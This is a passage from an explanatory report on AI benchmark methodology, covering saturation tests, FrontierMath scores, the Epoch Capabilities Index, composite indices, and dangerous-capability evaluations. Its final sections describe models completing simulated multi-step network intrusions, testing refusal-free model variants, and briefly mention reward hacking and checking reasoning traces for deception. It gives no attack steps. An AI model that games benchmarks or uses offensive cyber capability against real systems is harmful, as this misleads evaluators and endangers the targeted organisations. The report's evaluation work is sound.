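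The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a benchmark that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck. Faulty items make the distinction harder, because they can hold the best possible score well below 100%. A test for saturation that allows for them could have three steps:

1. Score the models only on the items that an audit found sound, and estimate the share r of faulty items that the audit missed.
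2. Check whether the best model's 95% interval reaches 1 − r.
3. Check whether a paired comparison can separate the leading models.

The benchmark is saturated for the leading models if their scores are indistinguishable and the interval reaches the ceiling. If their scores are indistinguishable but the interval doesn't reach the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

The first step matters because models sometimes pass faulty items. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark looked saturated because the best score was close to the maximum possible for a model that failed every broken task. But if 31 of the top model's passes came from broken tasks, it scored only about 89% on the other 418, with an interval of roughly 86% to 92%. It would then still have had room to improve, unless at least 8% of those 418 were also faulty.

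### How long benchmarks last

GPQA lasted about two years, which was unusually long. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best public score more than tripled in eight months. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was meant to last much longer than GPQA. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, and each problem condenses several weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

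The tier lasted 14 months:

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 comes from the correction of faulty problems.

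QbitAI reports that in September 2026 Astra solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

It is easier for every problem to be solved at least once than for one model to solve them all, because the first standard counts a success by any model on any attempt. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in the original version, all models together had solved 17.

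By the three-step test, Tier 4 is saturated for the two best models in the table. The corrected version has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. With so few problems and so high a score, the usual formula would give a confidence interval that extends above 100%. Wilson's method avoids this and gives about 87% to 99.6%. This interval reaches the ceiling if even 1% of the remaining problems are faulty.

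QbitAI reports a later score of 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, or 37 of 41, three fewer than Astra. If the two models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. Even if Astra solved everything that Fable 5 did, leaving only three problems on which they differed, there would be a 25% chance (2 × 0.5³) of all three favouring the same model. We therefore can't tell from their Tier 4 results which model is better.

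The set was too small for fine comparisons even when scores were low. GPT-5 Pro set the record by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant. Later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held out, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Even this 30-point gap is not quite significant (p is about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test).

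### Are hard benchmarks becoming too expensive?

If a benchmark costs millions of dollars and takes months to build, models may saturate it before its builders get much value from it. The host of Epoch AI's podcast raised this concern with Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, adding that models might solve the tasks before a six-month project is finished.

Adamczewski agreed that costs are rising but expects the benefits to rise too, because knowing what AI can do becomes more important as it grows more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, he said, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. He also recommended releasing a few sample tasks early and abandoning the project if models solve them. In his view, even a benchmark that models saturate on release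 is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

AI can also help build benchmarks. Adamczewski guessed that it had doubled his speed, though he said he was very uncertain. Burnham didn't think it helped much with finding problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems.

Epoch AI's article on classic reasoning benchmarks argues that benchmark builders can still find hard tasks if they give up one familiar feature: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or problems that human experts can solve. Some of these hard tasks take little work to build. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models where in the instructions each part first appears, and the best models scored only about 40%.

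Epoch builds benchmarks, so its optimism is unsurprising, but its examples do show that hard tasks still exist. Its argument about revenue is less reassuring, because although AI companies can afford more benchmarks, if they pay for them, more benchmarks will have the conflict of interest that FrontierMath had.

Long or hard-to-grade tasks also make it expensive to collect enough results. If two models' results differ on a fifth of 40 such tasks, an evaluator can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) allowed each model up to $300 per problem to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. One run of the whole set could cost $20,400, and ten runs $204,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). At scores this low, the benchmark separates models as poorly as a saturated one, because a two-problem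 lead over a model that solved none could easily be chance.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he has studied both where benchmarks went wrong and why they drove progress anyway. One possible explanation for that progress is that a flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly, as ImageNet's original test set did.

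A benchmark can rank models correctly even when every score is wrong, as long as the error affects all the models in much the same way. If every model fails the broken items, for instance, all the scores fall by the same proportion and their order doesn't change.

The correction of FrontierMath is a good test of this argument because GPT-5.5 Pro's reported score on Tier 4 nearly doubled. The rankings remained similar, as expected.

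However, this was a fairly easy test for a ranking to pass because the models' scores were far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and newer models scored several times higher, so even a crude benchmark would have put them in roughly the right order. Buyers and journalists mostly care about how adjacent models at the top of the ranking compare, and chance affects those comparisons much more. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88% and about 75% on the corrected tier, a difference of about five problems. Even if Fable 5 solved every problem that GPT-5.5 did, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time.

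Errors that affect some models more than others can also change rankings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped ranks on SWE-Bench Pro when evaluators used a different harness, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on Omni-MATH under a different AI judge. Contamination and reward hacking can have the same effect, because they raise some models' scores but not others'.

Evaluators can show how much of a ranking is due to chance. They can draw items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, rank the models again, and do this thousands of times. If a model comes first in 60% of these samples and second or third in the rest, "first to third" describes its position better than "first". A ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps between models, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the leading model is worth twice the price of the next one.

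## How are benchmarks from different domains combined?

Buyers, forecasters and regulators often want to know how capable a model is overall, but a benchmark covers only one kind of task. Evaluators therefore run benchmarks from several domains and either report the scores side by side or combine them into a single number, called a composite index. In both cases, the result depends on which domains they include.

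### Planning the coverage

An evaluator should start from the work that the claim is about, and only then look at what benchmarks exist. Suppose an engineering firm wants to test the claim "this model can do most of our desk work". The evaluator lists the domains this work involves, finds benchmarks for each and notes what they leave out:

| Domain | Possible benchmarks | Gap for this firm |
|---|---|---|
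| Mathematics | FrontierMath, ProofBench | Rough estimates from incomplete data |
| Science | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | Weighing up conflicting studies |
| Code | DeepSWE, FrontierCode | The firm's own scripts |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0 | Specialised design software |
| Long documents | Fiction.liveBench (questions about long stories) | Contracts and technical specifications |
| Vision | GeoBench (working out where a photo was taken), VPCT (predicting where a ball will land) | Engineering drawings |
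| Professional work | GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Conversations with clients |

The importance of a gap in benchmark coverage depends on how much of the work falls into it. Suppose a firm's staff spend 30% of their time on drawings and client meetings, which the benchmarks don't cover, and a model succeeds at 80% of everything else. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. A few dozen questions about the firm's own drawings would narrow that range, but another mathematics benchmark wouldn't.

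All the benchmarks in the table come from Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists the 59 that went into its composite index in September 2026. Eight of the 59 test mathematics, counting the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately, and at least seven test programming. OSWorld and its successor test computer use, and Fiction.liveBench is the only obvious test of reading long documents. The list has no obvious test of audio or of languages other than English.

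Epoch AI started its benchmarking hub with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, partly because they were easy to run and many researchers already used them.

A domain with many benchmarks can still have gaps. For an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos models, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit. An attacker also has to find a weakness to exploit, so the benchmarks may provide little evidence of how well a model can carry out a full attack.

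### Why a plain average fails

Models rarely have scores on all the same benchmarks, because developers choose which results to publish and evaluators seldom run new benchmarks on old models.

Averaging whatever scores are available can favor a model that hasn't been run on the harder tests. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, for an average of 57.5%, while model B has been run only on the easy test and scored 73%. B comes out well ahead, although A scored 15 points higher on the only test they share.

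Comparing models only on the tests they share can fail for models from different years, which may have no useful test in common. An old model scores zero on FrontierMath, and all recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula:

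predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the item response formula from earlier with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 140, the hard test has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.2. If model A has an ability of 150, its predicted scores are:

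- easy test: 0.2 × (150 − 140) = 2, which gives 88%
- hard test: 0.2 × (150 − 155) = −1, which gives 27%

Model B's 73% on the easy test corresponds to an ability of 145. The formula predicts that B would have scored 12% on the hard test, which would have lowered its average to 42.5%. The index therefore ranks A above B even though B took only one test.

Real models show similar differences between tests. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 and scores of 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

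Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch has to infer them from models that took more than one test. Turning the formula around gives:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. Model A's 88% puts it 10 points above the easy test, and its 27% puts it 5 points below the hard one, so the hard test must be 15 points harder. Every model that took both tests provides another estimate of this distance. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a chain of overlapping tests can connect two models that have no test in common.

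Some of the links between benchmarks are weak. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

A benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability near that level, while WeirdML works over a wider range.

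The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not "15% better" than one with 130. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a 10-point gain multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 7.4, which would raise a score of 50% to 88%.

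### How certain the index is

According to Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, the researcher who leads the project, Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the index on 4 November 2026. This version produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their values.

The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the predicted score, observed scores have a standard deviation of:

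2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's own noise level. With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for a predicted score of 50% and 6 points for one of 90%. A noisy benchmark has less influence on a model's ECI than a consistent one.

Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are a poor guide to ability. A drawback is that a new model that does extremely well on most of its tests may not get an ECI until it is tested on harder ones.

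Small leads on the index are doubtful. In September 2026, before the switch, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. In the same period, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's older o3 model an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the newer models' intervals are about as wide, a 2-point lead is close to the uncertainty in a single model's value. The best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 2 points is about seven weeks of progress.

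Values also change when Epoch AI refits the index, and it warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even if none of the model's own scores have changed. The set of benchmarks changes too. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 in June 2026. The safest comparison is between values from the same edition.

The same caution applies to adaptations of the method. Online notes titled *Epoch AI* describe a version that Anthropic computes mostly from internal benchmarks, with values that aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

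### What Epoch's adjustments can distort

Before fitting the index, Epoch adjusts the scores for guessing, known errors and differences in test settings. It also has to decide how to handle missing results.

Epoch rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. If g is the score expected from guessing, a score of s becomes (s − g)/(1 − g), so 40% on a test with four options per question becomes 20%. This assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, would score about 50%, which becomes 33%.

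Models can also score below the guessing level. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's tests because it often didn't follow the required answer format. After rescaling, its score would be negative, and the fit would treat it as almost zero, so the index wouldn't distinguish bad formatting from a complete lack of knowledge.

When a benchmark's error rate is known, Epoch divides the score by the share of problems without errors. The old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had an error rate of 43%, so a score of 40% becomes about 70%. Like the earlier ceiling calculation, this overstates a model's score if it passed some of the broken problems. Epoch doesn't correct scores on benchmarks that nobody has audited, so undetected errors make those benchmarks look harder than they are.

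If a model has results at several levels of reasoning effort or from several providers, Epoch uses the highest score on each benchmark. This suits an index meant to capture the upper end of a model's abilities, but it favours models that evaluators have tested more often. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The best setting may also differ between benchmarks, so the ECI can combine results that no single setting would produce.

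The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is calculated only from the results that exist, so missing scores need no adjustment. This is fair if a model would have done about as well on the missing tests as its other scores suggest, but not if its developer publishes only flattering results. For example, if a model performs at an ECI level of 167 in coding but 161 in mathematics, and its developer reports only coding benchmarks, its ECI will be close to 167.

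Epoch reduces this risk by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can't do much about developers who train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail the best closed ones.

The choice of benchmarks has much the same effect as weighting them, although nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without changing any questions. They also acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so models that are good at these may rank higher than they would with a broader set.

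### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is easier to calculate, because it is a weighted average of tests that each ranked model is meant to take. Version 4.0, from January 2026, had ten tests in four categories, each of which counted for a quarter of the total:

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (professional tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) |
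| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode |
| General | AA-LCR (long documents), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), IFBench (following instructions) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (physics research problems) |

This version had no vision test and no separate mathematics test, so the engineering firm would have to look elsewhere for evidence about either.

Equal weights are easy to understand, but they may not suit a particular reader. Suppose two models get these scores:

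| Model | Agents | Coding | General | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 44 | 44 | 54 | 54 | 49 |

C has the higher average, but coding scores are irrelevant to a company that never writes software, and without them D leads by 50.7 to 46.7. Readers who can see the category scores can apply their own weights.

Changing the version of an index causes a bigger problem, because scores from different versions can't be compared directly. For version 4.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, on which the best models already scored very highly, and added harder tests. The top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had become worse.

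As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 90% on three old tests and 60% on seven others, for an average of 69%. If Artificial Analysis replaces the three old tests with new ones on which the model scores 20%, the average drops to 48%. A chart that joined scores from both versions would show a 21-point drop even though the model hadn't changed. To make a valid comparison over time, Artificial Analysis has to run the new tests on the old models too, which it can't do once developers have withdrawn those models.

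Artificial Analysis has changed the index's contents again since January, for example by replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, so a score from the index needs a version number.

The ECI is less affected by such changes. When Epoch adds a hard benchmark, the low scores raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty, so the models' values don't fall. But readers need a statistical model to understand how a set of scores became an ECI of 166, whereas they can check the Artificial Analysis average with a calculator and see which tests lowered it. That transparency probably makes the average more useful for comparing this month's models on a fixed set of tests, but the ECI is better for following progress over several years.

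### One number or a profile by domain?

A composite index is most useful if models that do well in one domain also do well in others. To check whether they do, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

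Scores on benchmarks from different domains correlate almost as strongly as scores on benchmarks from the same domain, which supports combining them into one number. But some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.9 could be due to chance.

Including models of very different ages also inflates the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. A mathematics test and a coding test will both rank GPT-5 above GPT-2, but this doesn't help a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month. Among recent models, the correlations may be much lower.

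In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum gave a positive weight to every benchmark listed and accounted for about half of the variance. He interprets it as general capability.

The second was only borderline significant. Models ranked high on it if they did well on tasks that require acting on a computer but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

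Burnham's method may exaggerate the general component. He filled in many missing scores with estimates from the five most similar cases in the data, which tends to make the data look more regular than they are. Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how many abilities underlie the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilić, who found only one. Kearns also found a single dominant factor in his data, but it split into three when he transformed the scores.

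Burnham describes two possible reasons why one number might summarise today's scores well. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The difference matters when predicting performance in domains that nobody has tested. In the deep world, the engineering firm could expect a model with a higher ECI to also be better at reading drawings, whereas in the contingent world this would depend on whether developers had worked on drawings. Burnham regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries as stronger evidence. The firm would be wise to test models on drawings itself.

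The ECI formula also gives each model a single ability, C, and a higher C means a higher predicted score on every benchmark with a positive slope, so models should rank in the same order on all of these benchmarks. A single scale like this can't describe both people and models. Most adults find ARC-AGI's puzzles fairly easy but non-specialists do only slightly better than chance on GPQA, while many language models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

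The exceptions among models are smaller, but they matter when choosing a model. Ho and colleagues' formula predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores (an average R² of 0.81). But on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to measure this unevenness. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, then estimates each model's ability again from its mathematics or software engineering scores alone. The results for September 2026 were:

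| Model | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A company choosing a coding model by the general index alone would have picked Astra. On a coding benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, the general values predict scores of 55% for Astra and 45% for Fable 5.1, while the software engineering values predict 45% for Astra and 60% for Fable 5.1.

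Such profiles can change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's coding advantage has lasted through most generations, but its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. The mathematics values for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general values.

Two composite indices from the same company can also give different impressions of whether a model is good value. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra made large gains on the Coding Agent Index, where it equalled Claude Fable 5 at a lower cost. On the Intelligence Index, Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer tokens, but cost more overall because of its higher prices.

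A profile of separate scores is more informative than an average when a job needs several abilities. Suppose a model reads engineering drawings correctly 50% of the time and does the resulting calculations correctly 95% of the time. Its average is 72.5%, but if the two kinds of error are independent, it will correctly finish only about 47.5% of jobs that need both.

Profiles also have weaknesses. Epoch requires only two benchmarks for a domain value, so one contaminated or badly graded test can distort that value far more than it would distort the general index. Domain values only compare a model with other models. Astra's 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering mean that it is further ahead of other models in mathematics, but they don't show that it solves a larger share of the problems people face in mathematics than in software engineering. The values also can't show which domain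 is improving faster, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

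## What changes when benchmarks test for dangerous capabilities?

Developers also use benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, or could do AI research largely on its own. Several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they consider too dangerous without stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. A developer may delay or restrict a model that reaches a threshold.

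A developer usually benefits from a high benchmark score, as in mathematics, but a low score on a weapons test means fewer restrictions and an earlier release. The developer can therefore benefit from using a weak harness or a small token budget, which can lower the score.

### How developers test for a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three common types of assessment:

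| Assessment | What evaluators check | How it can rule out risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Whether a new model scores higher than an older one on the same benchmarks | The new model is no more capable than one already judged safe | Benchmarks may miss a narrow improvement that matters to an attacker |
| Bottleneck | Whether the model has an ability that experts consider a barrier to causing harm | The model lacks the ability, so the barrier remains | Experts may have chosen the wrong barrier |
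| Threat simulation | Whether the model makes a difference in a realistic imitation of an attack | People do no better with the model than without it | The imitation leaves out parts of the real situation |

A relative assessment is often enough for a model well behind the frontier, and it can use public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks. A model that outperforms all earlier ones usually needs closer assessment. For biology, evaluators might compare its answers to laboratory troubleshooting questions with specialists' answers. For cyber attack, they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. For AI research, they can use engineering tasks from METR's RE-Bench, with scores scaled against experts' solutions.

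Evaluators then have to decide what score would be worrying, which the Forum calls one of the hardest parts of a bottleneck assessment. Many use expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, they take this as evidence that the barrier still exists. This assumes that someone well below expert level couldn't cause serious harm.

### What a low score can rule out

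Suppose a novice would need a model's help with every step of an attack:

harm with the model's help ⇒ the model can do step 1 ∧ step 2 ∧ … ∧ step n

If a novice needs the model's help with every step of a route to harm, a low score on any one step can rule out that route. A high score shows only that the model can help with that step, and the model may still fail at another.

The argument depends on the low score reflecting a real inability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget.

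Evaluators try to match what a real attacker could do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, and possibly training it further on the dangerous skill, because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals. It also advises leaving a margin for techniques that people discover after release. Even then, testing one model at a time can miss what an attacker could do by combining two, such as one that plans well and another that carries out the details well.

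The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. An evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and even a 1% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

A low score can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, the UK's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed after getting stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The failure was therefore poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of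 10 attempts.

### What a high score leaves open

Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a particular skill in isolation, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. In biology, even a perfect score on written questions is weak evidence that someone could obtain restricted materials or do the practical work.

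People disagree about how much such scores mean. In its June 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores can't settle this dispute, because they are consistent with both models being dangerous and with neither being dangerous.

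### When models pass the tests

Once a model passes every test for a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer use those tests to rule the capability out. The developer can build harder tests, which takes time, or act as though the model has reached the threshold.

AISI ran into this problem with its set of short cyber tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a deliberately small token budget. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to estimate a time horizon.

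OpenAI's cyber classifications in 2026 illustrate the precautionary approach. Under the framework it published in April 2025, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first time it had applied that level to a launch. In August, it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

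The "High" classification in February was therefore a precaution and didn't mean that OpenAI had measured a high level of danger. Plotting these classifications as a record of capability would mix measurements with precautions.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. "Threshold not crossed" therefore doesn't mean that a model offers such attackers little help. A benchmark alone can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because somebody has to decide how much help is too much.

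The case for precaution is that overlooking a dangerous capability would do far more damage than an unnecessary restriction. But restrictions also hinder biologists developing vaccines and security staff looking for flaws in their own systems. If a developer keeps a precaution for years without better tests, nobody will know whether it was worth hindering their work.

### Who writes the questions, and who checks them?

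Few people understand dangerous biological procedures well enough to write questions about them, and many of the possible reviewers know the question writers or have worked on the same tests. An open call with cash prizes, like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, would be a poor way to find more experts because it would reward strangers for writing down hazardous information.

Evaluators also can't publish the most relevant questions, because those might help the people they are worried about. Public benchmarks such as WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) instead test related knowledge. This makes them safer to share, but evaluators then have to make another inference, from a model knowing the related facts to it being able to cause harm.

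Secrecy makes errors harder to find, and errors in a weapons benchmark can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose a developer investigates any model that scores at least 80%, the experts' average, but a quarter of the questions have wrong answer keys. A model that answers every question correctly would score 75% and appear to be below expert level. If the benchmark had errors like those in FrontierMath, outsiders would have no way to notice.

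Outside evaluators can help only if they get enough access. Developers have often given them little time, limited information about the model, or only a version with its safeguards on. OpenAI says it now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and shares reasoning traces where evaluators need them to check for deception. As with other private benchmarks, independent experts could also check a sample of the questions, and the developer could publish the error rate.

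### AISI's simulated networks

Evaluators can use a simulated network to test a whole attack without endangering anyone. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which is modeled on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

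With so few attempts, the increase from 3 to 6 successes could easily be chance (p is about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). The 95% interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it had improved.

Long chains also magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would complete it 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a model can appear to make no progress for months and then complete an attack fairly often after a modest improvement.

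The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. It has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then built harder networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

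This answers only part of the objection to The Last Ones. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had switched off one standard security feature for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the Centre's deputy technology chief noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

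AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or a human partner might improve it. This is correct for performance on Zero Energy, but less clear for attacks on real companies, where defenders, which Zero Energy lacks, would make the task harder.

### A trial in a real laboratory

For biological weapons, the closest equivalent is testing whether novices do laboratory work better with a model's help. In mid-2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

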